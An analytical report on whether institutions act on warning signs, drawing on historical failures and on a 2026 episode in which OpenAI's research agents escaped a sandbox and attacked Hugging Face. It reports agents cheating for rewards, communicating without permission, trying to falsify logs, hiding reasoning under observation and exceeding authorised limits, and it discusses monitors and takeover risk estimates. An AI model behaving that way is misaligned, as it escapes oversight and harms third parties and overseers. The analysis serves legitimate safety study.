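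That estimate assumed that only one crew in a hundred would respond wrongly. By December, two crews were known to have faced the fault on an airline flight. One crashed, and the other needed a third pilot's help. If one crew in four failed, the risk would be 25 times as high, and the chance of a crash before July would rise to about 50%. Two crews are too few to establish the true rate, but their flights and the simulator test that Boeing had not disclosed made one in a hundred hard to believe.

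The committee could not find out which senior FAA officials had seen the analysis. Ali Bahrami, the agency's head of aviation safety, told investigators he did not know its details. In February 2019 he and his colleagues described the Lion Air crash to members of Congress as a "one-off". On 10 March an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed, killing all 157 people on board. China, the European Union and Canada grounded the aircraft before the FAA did on 13 March.

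In a later draft survey, 49% of the FAA staff who responded believed the agency would not address safety concerns, and 34% named fear of retribution as a reason people stayed silent. An experienced regulator can evidently have the same trouble getting staff to report concerns as a young AI company.

A defender of the argument could reply that authorities around the world grounded the MAX, and that it was still out of service 18 months later. The safeguards did eventually catch the fault, but only after 346 people had died. Catching faults after accidents protects air travel as a whole, but it would not protect people from a danger whose first or second disaster was irreversible.

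### A refusal that worked

In September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company applied to sell thalidomide in the United States. Doctors in West Germany and Britain were already prescribing the drug widely as a sedative. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gave the application to Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who had joined the agency the month before. Under the law of the time, a company could start selling a new drug after 60 days unless the agency objected.

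Kelsey repeatedly found the evidence of safety inadequate and sent the application back, restarting the 60 days each time, while Merrell complained to her and her superiors. Early in 1961 she read a letter in a British medical journal reporting nerve damage in patients taking thalidomide, and she began asking for evidence that the drug was safe in pregnancy. That November, doctors in West Germany and Australia linked it to severe malformations in newborns. Merrell withdrew its application in March 1962. Thalidomide harmed more than 10,000 babies worldwide, but few in the United States.

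Kelsey needed much less evidence than Thiokol's engineers. She only had to show that Merrell had not proved thalidomide safe, without proving that it was dangerous. Merrell did not pay her, and her superiors backed her. She also had some luck, because she had no evidence of birth defects when she first refused approval, and doctors abroad found them during the delay.

Her authority covered sales, but companies could give unapproved drugs to doctors for trials with very little supervision. Merrell had sent out more than two million tablets this way, and some pregnant women took them. A rule that applies only when a product goes on sale would not have covered the test that led to the attack on Hugging Face either.

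One famous refusal is also weak evidence of how often regulators get such decisions right. An official who rejected every new drug would have stopped thalidomide too, along with many useful medicines.

| Case | Who saw a danger | What it would have taken to stop | Where the five steps failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger | Thiokol's engineers | In effect, proof that the joint would fail | Action at Thiokol, then report within NASA |
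| 737 MAX before the crashes | A Boeing employee acting for the FAA | A warning to the FAA and a change to the design | Report |
| 737 MAX between the crashes | The FAA's own analysts | Grounding an aircraft already in service | Action |
| Thalidomide in the United States | Kelsey, who suspected other harms first | A finding that the evidence was inadequate | Nowhere for sales; Merrell's trials went almost unchecked |

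In the two failures at the action step, the product was already in use and somebody had to justify stopping it. Kelsey's case was different because the product could not yet be sold, and the company had to show why it should be. An AI developer that wants its staff to halt dangerous runs could likewise require a reason to continue a run after certain warning signs, as OpenAI's new rules for its on-call staff do.

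### Who exposes fraud

Individual cases cannot show how often checks succeed, but researchers have studied fraud in larger samples. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They started from shareholder lawsuits and traced who first exposed each one.

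No single group accounted for most detections. In their tally, employees made about 17% of them, the press and industry-specific regulators about 13% each, auditors about 10%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the regulator with the most direct responsibility, about 7%. This supports the optimists' belief in many overlapping safeguards. It also suggests that the bodies with a formal duty to look are often not the ones that find the problem.

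About four in five of the employees whose names became public said they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or seen their duties changed. Financial rewards made a visible difference. In health care, where people who expose fraud against the government can claim a share of the money it recovers, employees revealed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. The new laws for AI whistleblowers compensate people for retaliation but offer no reward for a correct warning.

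These figures cover only detected frauds. *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?*, a 2023 paper by the same three economists, estimates the rest using the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen over Enron in 2002. Andersen's former clients had to find new auditors. Investors, journalists and regulators also examined the clients' accounts much more closely. If these companies had been about as likely to commit fraud as others, the extra scrutiny must explain any additional fraud found among them.

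Suppose that in one period people find fraud at 1% of ordinary companies and at 3% of companies under extra scrutiny. If the true rate is the same in both groups, ordinary checks find at most a third of the fraud, and exactly a third only if the extra scrutiny finds all of it. The economists' actual estimate was also about one third, so roughly two thirds of corporate fraud normally goes undetected. They also estimated that about 10% of large listed companies were committing fraud in any given year.

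AI companies have no comparable estimate, although OpenAI's admission in July 2026 prompted a similar burst of scrutiny. If all developers had searched their records with the same method, researchers could have compared the results with what ordinary monitoring had already found. A third would be a poor result for AI monitoring.

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners surveys its members about a different kind of fraud, in which people steal from or deceive their own employer. The 2024 edition of its *Report to the Nations* covered 1,921 cases. Tips revealed 43% of them, over three times as many as any other method, and just over half of the tips came from employees. Internal audits found about 14%, and the typical fraud had run for a year before anyone found it. Like the 2010 study, the survey includes only frauds that someone discovered.

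Both kinds of fraud have a counterpart in AI. An agent that acts against its developer resembles a dishonest employee, and the company has good reason to want to know. The survey is more relevant to this case. The work of Dyck, Morse and Zingales is more relevant when a company hides what its agents have done, which resembles deceiving shareholders. An employee who speaks up is then acting against management. In both cases, tips depend on people who work close enough to notice something odd, and there will be fewer of them as agents take over more of the work inside AI companies.

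### Whether careful organisations can avoid disaster

Researchers have argued for decades about whether better management could prevent such failures. Charles Perrow, an American sociologist, was pessimistic. In *Normal Accidents*, published in 1984 and prompted by the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, he argued that some systems are bound to have serious accidents because of two properties:

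- *Interactive complexity* means that small faults can combine in ways that nobody planned for and that operators cannot understand at the time.
- *Tight coupling* means that one event quickly triggers the next, with little slack in which to step in.

Perrow called accidents in a system with both properties "normal", meaning that they follow from the design even if they are rare. Adding safety devices can make things worse, because each device is another part that can fail or mislead the operators.

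A group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, studied organisations that seemed to contradict him. Aircraft carriers, air traffic control centres and a well-run nuclear power plant did dangerous work every day with remarkably few disasters. The group found that these *high-reliability organisations* put safety ahead of output, trained constantly, used backups and praised people for reporting their own mistakes. On a carrier's deck, even a very junior sailor could stop a landing.

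Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, tested both theories on American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety*, published in 1993. The United States had never had an accidental nuclear detonation or started a nuclear war by mistake, but that record was weak evidence of high reliability. Even if the chance of accidental war were about 6% a year, there would be about a one-in-twenty chance of getting through 45 years without one. Sagan therefore looked for near misses. If the Berkeley researchers were right, he should find few dangerous ones, and organisations that learned from them. If Perrow was right, he should find many, including some that safety systems had caused.

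He found a good deal of evidence that fitted Perrow's view. On 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, saw a figure, probably a bear, climbing the fence and set off the sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring caused the alarm to sound as the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off, and an officer drove onto the runway to stop them. Three days later, radar operators in New Jersey reported a missile launched from Cuba because someone was running a test tape when an ordinary object appeared on the screens.

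A 1968 bomber crash is the clearest example of a safeguard that created a danger. The Air Force kept a bomber carrying nuclear weapons in the air near its early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland, partly so that the crew could report whether a loss of contact with the base meant a Soviet attack. One of these bombers caught fire and crashed on the ice a few miles away. If it had hit the radar station and cut off communications, commanders might have mistaken the accident for a Soviet attack.

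Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory explained this history better. He also found that military units had reasons to play down their mistakes, which prevented others from learning from those mistakes. The Berkeley researchers could fairly reply that in each case somebody checked, waited or drove onto a runway, and no war followed. The evidence supports Perrow's view of how often safeguards fail in unexpected combinations, but it is less clear whether alert people can keep stopping those failures before they become disasters.

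OpenAI's July tests had both of Perrow's properties. Agents that were supposed to work alone combined their discoveries, and at Hugging Face they took control of several groups of machines within hours. Crews in high-reliability organisations also had the advantage of practising with equipment that stayed much the same for years, whereas a frontier AI developer may deploy a new model every few months.

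### What AI developers lack, and what they have

A doctor who ignores a serious danger to patients can lose the right to practise, and a lawyer can be disbarred. Because of such rules, professionals who refuse an order can give a reason their employer will understand, and colleagues outside the company will judge the refusal. Nobody needs a licence to train an AI model, and no professional body can ban someone from doing it. The Association for Computing Machinery, the largest society of computer scientists, can expel members who break its code of ethics, which puts the public good first, but expelled members can go on working. American licensing boards introduced an exam for professional software engineers in 2013 and dropped it in 2019, after fewer than 100 people had taken it.

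Licences would help less than one might expect. Most American states exempt engineers who work for manufacturers, which means many engineers at companies like Thiokol and Boeing have had no licence to lose either. Aviation and spaceflight relied more on formal reviews, in which specific people had to certify that specific parts were safe. AI companies could adopt such reviews without creating a new profession, but there would still be no outside body to discipline someone who signed dishonestly.

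Engineers in the older industries also understood their hazards better. Boisjoly could explain that cold hardens the rubber rings, so they fill gaps poorly, and he still lost the argument. Someone who finds an AI agent copying keys can describe what it did, but usually cannot say what in the model caused it or when it will happen again, so her managers will find it even easier to demand more proof. Some AI models also adapt to tests, which rubber rings cannot do.

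AI companies have one large advantage because computers can record almost everything that agents do. Boisjoly had been trying since October to get more data on how cold affected the rings, but he had none to show when NASA asked. Kelsey depended on a letter in a foreign journal. An AI company that becomes suspicious can go back over months of activity, and AI can do most of the reading. Hugging Face reconstructed its break-in within hours this way. But somebody first has to order a search. Agents have also tried to falsify their records, so the advantage is greatest when the developer stores those records where the agents cannot reach them.

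### A named person with the power to refuse

In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) draw a proposal for AI from fifty older checks, ranging from football referees to bank supervisors. They argue that people mostly give control away by arranging organisations so that nobody can refuse. They propose putting a named person with something to lose at defined points in the process. Three of the four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions of this kind, so they have a stake in the proposal.

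Before each consequential decision, the company would record who supplied the evidence, who objected and what they said, who decided, and whether anyone could still reverse the decision. The objectors' names would not be made public. An outside supervisor, paid from a fund to which all developers contributed, would have the power to halt certain actions. Companies would also publish how long each new model took to build, how long outsiders took to check it, and a rule on which checks must finish before the next step.

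According to Carlucci and colleagues, AI developers' published safety frameworks identify someone who can expand the use of a model but do not say who inside the company has the authority to pause or restrict it. The companies may well have given somebody that authority without announcing it, but outsiders, and perhaps some employees, cannot tell whom to contact.

The Challenger case shows that having a named person responsible at a defined point is not enough to stop a dangerous launch. NASA asked for Thiokol's recommendation in writing, and Joseph Kilminster, the manager of the booster programme, faxed it that night. Boisjoly testified that nobody had polled him or asked him to help with the final version. The proposed record of objections might have done more, because it would have obliged Thiokol to write down that its engineers opposed the launch, and somebody at NASA's higher levels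 might have read it.

The Boeing employee who raised concerns in 2016 was also at a defined point, acting for the FAA, but Boeing paid him. Kelsey came closest to what Rosenbacke and colleagues want, since she was independent and had a clear decision to make and the power to make it. They acknowledge that even a check like this can fail. Switzerland's financial regulator worried about Credit Suisse for years and had strong powers over it, but never used the strongest before the bank collapsed in 2023.

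Personal responsibility can also make people too cautious, or cautious about the wrong things. A surgeon judged by his patients' death rate can lower it by turning away the sickest. Under the proposal, investigators would therefore judge whether the person weighed the evidence and answered objections, and would not punish a reasonable decision that turned out badly. They would find this hard after a disaster, when earlier warnings look obvious.

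Much also depends on the points at which the proposed supervisor can intervene. It could halt the start of a very large training run, the release of a very capable model, or a decision to let agents work outside a sandbox. OpenAI did none of these on 7 July 2026, when it restarted its hacking tests in a sandbox that it believed it had repaired. A better rule would also require someone to sign off on any restart after a security incident, and whoever signed that day would have had to explain why the agents had taken over a server.

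## What companies and governments did after the July 2026 attack

OpenAI had to decide at least twice more that year whether to restart its models. By then, unlike on 7 July, everyone involved knew that its agents had escaped and broken into another company. Someone had seen the danger, recognised it and reported it, so these decisions tested whether people with authority would act in time.

Measures announced after an accident can sound firm but change little. To judge each one, it helps to ask whether anyone can enforce it, who can check it, and whether it would have prevented the July attack.

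### OpenAI's first pause

OpenAI stopped much more than the hacking test. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately halted runs on its research machines in which a frontier model could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It soon restored a limited way of running code, then reviewed the halted jobs one at a time.

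For two weeks, OpenAI also stopped *reinforcement learning*, the stage of training that rewards a model for results, on the latest models it meant to release. It announced this on 18 August, apparently after the two weeks had ended. Its largest planned run stayed on hold longer. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued.

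The company reported "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimated that its new monitoring needs about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. Experts told Fortune that the computing for the investigation alone probably cost $4 million to $15 million.

The attack was only one reason for the slowdown. On 7 August OpenAI had announced that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability, the highest on the company's scale. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no frontier developer had previously committed to slowing one of its own models because of hacking risks.

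OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August, 39 days after linking its agents to the breach and two days after publishing its account of the causes. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) described how agents cheated to earn rewards, persisted with tasks that seemed impossible, communicated without permission and adopted goals from one another. The evidence about impossible tasks is particularly strong. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack were among those 198.

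OpenAI could therefore plausibly explain what had triggered the agents' behavior, but it was less sure how training had produced agents that would behave this way. It believed they had learned to communicate from exercises that let agents work in teams, and that rewards for probing their surroundings "may have contributed" to the later hacking. METR's investigation had excluded this question, so no outsider had checked OpenAI's answer. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI’s reports on its AI agents’ attack on Hugging Face*, also asked why the company had failed to preserve about 10% of the agents' logs.

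On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level, and two days later it began releasing the model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported a test based on the July attack, in which models worked on the hardest ExploitGym tasks and could try to break into nearby decoy systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to break into the decoys in 56% of tests, while Astra never tried.

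This is a large improvement, but a small number of tests cannot rule out rare behaviour. If OpenAI ran 100 tests, for example, a model that attacked the decoys 3% of the time would have about a 5% chance of passing them all. Astra had also shown signs of concealing its reasoning when it knew someone was watching, which makes a perfect score harder to trust.

### The second pause

On 20 September, 23 days after the restart, a research model used a configuration error during training to gain limited internet access and contact an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run, then paused training and tool use for its most capable models. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, OpenAI says an automated monitor detected the escape.

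In May, word of agents on the internet had not reached the OpenAI leaders who could respond. When a similar sign appeared in September, the company halted its most advanced work. This is the best evidence that OpenAI had learned from the attack, although by then it was also under much closer public scrutiny.

OpenAI paused frontier model training for 11 days. It cut its training environments off from the internet and set teams of AI agents to break out of them, and some succeeded. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's statement that software flaws and misconfigured services had let agents "escape sandboxes, move between systems, and reach the live internet". One flaw was in Brotli, a compression tool that many websites rely on, so the exercise also helped protect other organisations.

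OpenAI repaired the faults and resumed training on 1 October. No outside body had to approve the restart. The public found out on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). At the end of the month, twenty House Democrats were asking Altman to keep the pause, which had ended weeks earlier.

OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Reuters reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* attributes the decision to safety concerns that OpenAI's researchers had raised. Before the July attack, executives had told two worried employees that tests had to proceed as fast as possible. This time, staff concerns appear to have changed a commercial decision. But shelving the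 release does not stop OpenAI from using the model internally, and the July agents escaped from an internal test.

In November OpenAI introduced Control Room, a system that directly controls internal use of its models. It must authorize every research job before a model can produce an answer, and any job in which a model acts as an agent needs an approved safety case. If a person or the monitor triggers a stop, the model stops producing output within 35 seconds. If Control Room breaks down, it blocks requests until it is working again. OpenAI had applied this rule to frontier research and was extending it to the rest.

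The 35 seconds start when a person decides to stop the job or the monitor triggers a stop. In June and July, weeks passed before anyone at OpenAI made that decision, and carrying it out took only hours. So Control Room alone would have made little difference on 27 June, when the on-call staff advised letting the test continue. It helps most when the monitor can stop a job without waiting for people who may dismiss the warning.

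### Anthropic's pauses

Anthropic halted its own hacking tests in July when it began searching its records. At the end of August, it announced that it had also paused some reinforcement learning for several weeks. Kahn reports that the company strengthened its sandboxes, added software to stop models that try to escape during tests, and tightened its requirements for outside evaluators.

On 30 November Amodei announced a longer delay. Anthropic had planned to begin *pretraining*, the first stage of training, for its next model in November, but moved the start to January. Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the decision and that the company would wait longer if its safety work was not satisfactory by then. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that more than 100 staff were moving to safety work.

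A company that slows down without having had an accident comes closer to what the argument for institutions requires. But delaying pretraining would not have prevented the July attack, because OpenAI's agents escaped while the company was testing models it had already built. Anthropic also decides for itself when its progress is good enough to continue.

### Pressure to keep going

According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei said the leading American developers are usually within a few months of each other and seldom lead Chinese models by more than six to twelve months. A company with a three-month lead would lose almost half of it by waiting six weeks. In February, Anthropic had dropped an earlier promise to pause if its models became too capable for it to control, citing competition from other developers.

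OpenAI says its September pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it had to make such choices without knowing whether other laboratories held themselves to similar standards. If every developer were willing to pause provided the others did, outside evaluators could solve much of this problem by confirming that everyone had stopped. But if one developer preferred to continue while its rivals waited, evaluators could only inform the rivals that they were falling behind, and somebody would have to enforce the pause.

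Companies also have to consider investors. A company preparing to sell shares has an obvious reason not to commit to delaying its next product. Anthropic announced its delay 11 days after raising $81 billion on 19 November in the largest initial share offering on record. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. One day's trading is not enough to show that investors welcomed the delay, but it weakens the assumption that they would punish any company that slowed down.

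In the United States, rival AI developers that agree to hold back their products risk breaking antitrust law, even if they do so for safety. Anthropic therefore called in August for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" through which developers could slow down together. A company can still pause alone, so antitrust fears do not explain why OpenAI restarted after 11 days.

Competition with China is a stronger argument against a long pause than a short one. Amodei still opposes stopping altogether, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build the most powerful AI first. But even if American companies are only six months ahead of China, a six-week delay would use up less than a quarter of that lead. They could pause for several weeks to investigate an accident and stay ahead, though perhaps not for the years that some critics want.

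Amodei also proposed laws that would bind every frontier developer. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security*, companies would have to assess risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally, and authorities could block a dangerous model after compulsory tests. Developers would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve its successors. Anthropic has begun a voluntary 14-day wait. Critics of Amodei's earlier proposals said tighter rules could restrict competition and give established companies more influence over industry standards.

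Within hours OpenAI published its own proposal. Developers would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities, and a company would have to prove its safeguards adequate before crossing each one. OpenAI did not specify who would enforce the limits. It wants to base them partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that scores from different laboratories are hard to compare and that perplexity does not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. Perplexity would also be a poor measure of persistence or willingness to cheat, which contributed more directly to the July attack.

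### Government inquiries

Governments mostly responded with questions. Representative Greg Casar was still waiting for the agents' logs in September, and Koch and two co-authors wrote in October that OpenAI had refused to tell members of Congress about other incidents. Axios reported that Senator Josh Hawley had opened his own inquiry. OpenAI can ignore a letter from one member of Congress, but a committee can subpoena the company.

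California's attorney general is investigating too. On 30 September, an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. The FTC can compel companies to provide documents. However, Axios reported that the FTC's inquiry began before OpenAI admitted responsibility for the attack, so it doesn't show that the government responded to the attack.

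Under the AI Act, the European Commission can demand information from a developer and fine one that refuses or gives misleading answers. If the Act covers research models, the Commission has far more power to get answers about them than a congressman who sends a letter.

Kahn, like the supporters of an NTSB for AI, wanted a regulator that could force companies to cooperate. But Kahn cites a report that in early September the Trump administration was asking other G20 members to support "Carolina Principles", which would discourage governments from creating new AI regulators.

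### The White House Accord

On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It commits each company to four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor models during training and deployment
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
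- an independent committee of the board that receives reports and ensures that the company fixes any problems

The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces much of the accord's wording. The first commitment covers the July attack almost exactly, since it requires companies to ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ...". Unlike many older rules, it applies to training as well as released products.

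But the Accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it "morally binding", and according to its text, turning the steps into law may make sense later. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify how to test a model. It also leaves open how much an auditor may see. As thezvi pointed out, OpenAI could therefore present its narrow November agreements with four evaluators as fulfilling the Accord.

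The Accord might have helped before July if an internal team had noticed that OpenAI's monitors were not running on its hacking tests. It would have done less about the on-call advice of 27 June or the restart of 7 July, because it does not specify who must stop a run or what must happen before a restart. OpenAI already had security staff and a board committee for safety, so much of what the Accord describes already existed in some form before the attack.

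Trump has ruled out slowing AI development. A few days before the signing he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and at the end of September he vowed never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported. American companies can therefore expect their government to ask them to explain their safeguards while putting little pressure on them to stop development.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

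After Trump met President Xi Jinping in September, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a wider dialogue, with another exchange due by November, according to Axios and Reuters. Kahn noted that before the meeting, Beijing had demanded proof that American AI companies faced comparable requirements on safety, disclosure and auditing. The Accord is a weak answer to that demand because it is voluntary.

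A channel could not have prevented the July attack, because OpenAI did not know that its agents were responsible. It could help in a later case. For example, if agents from an American laboratory broke into a Chinese power company, a quick explanation from Washington might persuade Beijing that the break-in was not a deliberate attack. But the American government would first have to learn of the break-in from the laboratory.

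| Measure | Can anyone outside the company enforce it? | Who can check it? | Would it have prevented the July attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pauses | No | OpenAI, and outsiders as far as it allows | Yes, if OpenAI had paused in June and fixed the cause |
| OpenAI's wider monitoring and Control Room | No | OpenAI, and outsiders as far as it allows | Probably, if the monitor had recognised the danger |
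| Anthropic's delay in pretraining | No | Anthropic and the METR team working there | No, because the models already existed |
| White House Accord | No | Auditors and a board committee | Possibly, by exposing the gap in monitoring |
| FTC, congressional and state inquiries | Some can compel evidence | The investigators | No, because they examine past conduct |
| US-China channel | No | The two governments | No |

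### Did the companies correct the problem?

People who trust institutions can cite several of the companies' responses as evidence. Within weeks of the attack, OpenAI accepted delays that it says were expensive. When another model escaped, a monitor detected it and the company stopped work that was much more valuable than a single test. OpenAI also shelved a model that exceeded its authority, and Anthropic slowed down without waiting for another accident.

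Critics reply that OpenAI restarted its largest run before any outsider had examined how training produced the attackers, and that another model then escaped within a month. OpenAI's agents found more flaws in late September, which suggests that its August repairs were far from complete. At least some of those flaws probably existed when the largest run restarted.

The bad news in the autumn makes the critics' case look stronger than it is, because most of the break-ins that became public after August had happened before OpenAI's new safeguards were in place. They include the Medicare case in June, Google's in May and Anthropic's in January. The escape of 20 September is the only incident that clearly happened after OpenAI restarted its largest run. KTVU also lists attempts to hack a Canadian government website, but Transluce, the evaluator that reported them, did not confidently attribute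 them to OpenAI.

On this evidence, OpenAI became much better at detecting and stopping its agents but improved less at containing them. That may be enough when an agent escapes only to consult a chatbot. It would protect less well against an agent that could do lasting damage before the monitor detected what it was doing. OpenAI also still decides when to restart after a pause, and it would face even more pressure to keep the next pause short if a rival were about to overtake it.

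### The comparison with COVID-19

The COVID-19 pandemic is a useful comparison because institutions recognised the danger late and then did far more than most people had thought possible. The World Health Organization (WHO) declared an international emergency on 30 January 2020, but many Western governments waited until mid-March to impose strict measures. In places where infections doubled every three days, waiting one more week meant about five times as many infections. The WHO later estimated that the pandemic caused nearly 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021.

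Governments have been willing to stop profitable industries in an emergency. Once they acted against COVID-19 in the spring of 2020, they closed schools, borders and entire industries. The United States enacted a relief package of about $2.2 trillion just over two weeks after the WHO called the outbreak a pandemic. Britain began giving the public a fully tested vaccine in December 2020, eleven months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. The previous fastest vaccine, for mumps, took about four years.

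Yudkowsky and Soares draw a gloomier lesson from COVID-19 in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Before the pandemic, some experts already worried about *gain-of-function* research, which can make viruses deadlier or more contagious in the lab. Researchers still dispute whether COVID-19 escaped from a lab. Yudkowsky and Soares take no side, but argue that even a small chance that it did should have led governments to ban the riskiest work, which few scientists do and which has brought little benefit. In August 2025 they found that such research continued worldwide with few restrictions, though the United States seemed inclined to stop funding it.

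The response to the July attack has so far been similar. OpenAI repaired its sandboxes and monitors, while governments left companies free to train more capable models. AI companies also have far more money at stake than the few laboratories that do gain-of-function research, so a ban or a long pause would be harder to achieve.

The emergency measures of 2020 are still relevant, but governments took them when hospitals were filling up. The July attack killed nobody, so it cannot show how governments would respond to an AI disaster on the scale of the pandemic. Societies could also survive a late response in 2020 because most infected people recovered and the virus could not plan around a lockdown, whereas an AI system that had escaped control might be able to plan around attempts to stop it.

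The vaccines came quickly partly because scientists had spent years studying related viruses and the technology behind the new vaccines. Governments could similarly prepare for an AI emergency by deciding in advance who may order a company to stop a training run and what evidence the company must provide before restarting it. At the start of December 2026, no American law settled either question for frontier developers, and Anthropic and OpenAI had only just published proposals for common rules.

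## How much the assumption changes estimates of takeover risk

Takeover risk depends on more than whether institutions would respond in time. AI systems might never become capable enough to take over, or developers might find it easy to build systems that never try. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, which funds work on AI risk, treated these questions separately, so readers can see how much his estimate depends on each.

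He considered systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. These systems also make plans and understand how gaining power over people would affect those plans. His argument has six premises about the years up to 2070, and he gives each one a probability that assumes the earlier premises are true.

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
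| 2. People have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| 3. It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power against people's wishes than systems that would but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| 6. That loss destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% |

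Multiplying Carlsmith's probabilities for the premises gives an overall estimate of about 5%. Takeover requires only the first five premises, so its probability is slightly higher, at 5.4%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He asked readers not to put much weight on any of these numbers. Optimistic and pessimistic inputs gave results from about 1% to about 40%, and his own central estimate varied with his mood between 1% and 10%.

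The assumption about institutions most directly affects the fifth premise. Halving that premise's probability to 20% lowers the total to about 2.6%, and doubling it to 80% raises the total to about 10.3%. Two people who agreed with Carlsmith about everything else could therefore reach totals that differ fourfold because they disagreed about how likely people were to regain control.

### Where the assumption enters Carlsmith's estimate

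Carlsmith uses *correction* for cases where people notice a system seeking power and prevent it from getting or keeping that power. Correction could be easy, as when a laboratory sees that a system has tried to open a Bitcoin wallet and shuts the system down. It would be much harder if the system had copied itself onto an unknown number of computers.

He thought correction might well be enough to avert catastrophe. Serious failures could lead to product recalls, new laws and even international bans. People have held back from profitable or powerful technologies before. Nuclear accidents helped reduce the use of nuclear power in the United States, for example, and countries have refrained from cloning humans.

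But he thought it overoptimistic to assume that early failures would provoke an adequate response. Developers who punish a system for lying might only teach it to avoid lies they can detect. Some developers would continue even if they knew the danger, which would put pressure on cautious competitors. Failures might also become rarer as systems improved, even if nobody had fixed the underlying fault. A system that understands why power is useful probably also understands why it should avoid getting caught, so systems might seek power openly only briefly, or never.

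Carlsmith compared this with climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to reach a consensus in the 1980s, yet the problem was still growing when he wrote. He acknowledged that harm from AI could be more sudden and easier to trace to its source, which would make a response more likely.

The assumption affects the third and fourth premises as well as the fifth. Carlsmith gave the fourth a 35% chance of being false partly because he expected many warning shots before a trillion dollars of damage, roughly six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. The third depends on institutions because regulation and legal liability make a system whose safety is in doubt less attractive to use. If better institutions halved the probabilities of the fourth and fifth premises, the total probability of catastrophe would fall to 1.3%. If worse institutions raised them to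 90% and 80%, the total would rise to 14.2%, about eleven times as high.

### Counting the same safeguard twice

Anyone who adjusts both premises has to avoid counting the same safeguard twice. The fifth premise applies only if AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage. In that case, regulators and developers have responded inadequately to earlier failures, which is a reason to expect less of them afterwards.

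Suppose institutions are equally likely to be strong or weak. If they are strong, the fourth premise has a 40% chance of being true and the fifth 20%. If they are weak, the chances are 90% and 60%. The averages are 65% and 40%, the same as Carlsmith's figures. Multiplying them gives 26%, which is too low, because the chance that both premises are true is 8% with strong institutions and 54% with weak ones, an average of 31%. Using 31% in Carlsmith's calculation raises the overall estimate from 5.1% to 6.1%.

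Carlsmith warned that people find it hard to imagine the earlier premises already being true, and so treat the premises as less connected than they are. He also noted that an argument with many premises can produce a low overall probability simply because people are reluctant to give any one premise a very high probability. Nate Soares, who reviewed the report, put the risk above 77%. He would rather list the things that must all go right for humanity to survive.

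### A simple model with five steps

All five steps from a sign to a timely action must succeed, so they form the kind of list Soares prefers. The figures below are invented to show how the arrangement of safeguards affects the result, and are not estimates.

Suppose a *channel*, meaning one route from a sign of danger to a timely action, has five steps, and each step succeeds 80% of the time if the earlier ones have. One channel then catches the danger with probability 0.8⁵, or about 33%. At least one of three independent channels catches it with probability 1 − 0.67³, or about 70%. If the three always fail together, the probability is still 33%. If there is a 10% chance of an attempt that would end in takeover unless somebody caught it, the risk of takeover is 6.7% with one channel and 3.0% with three independent ones.

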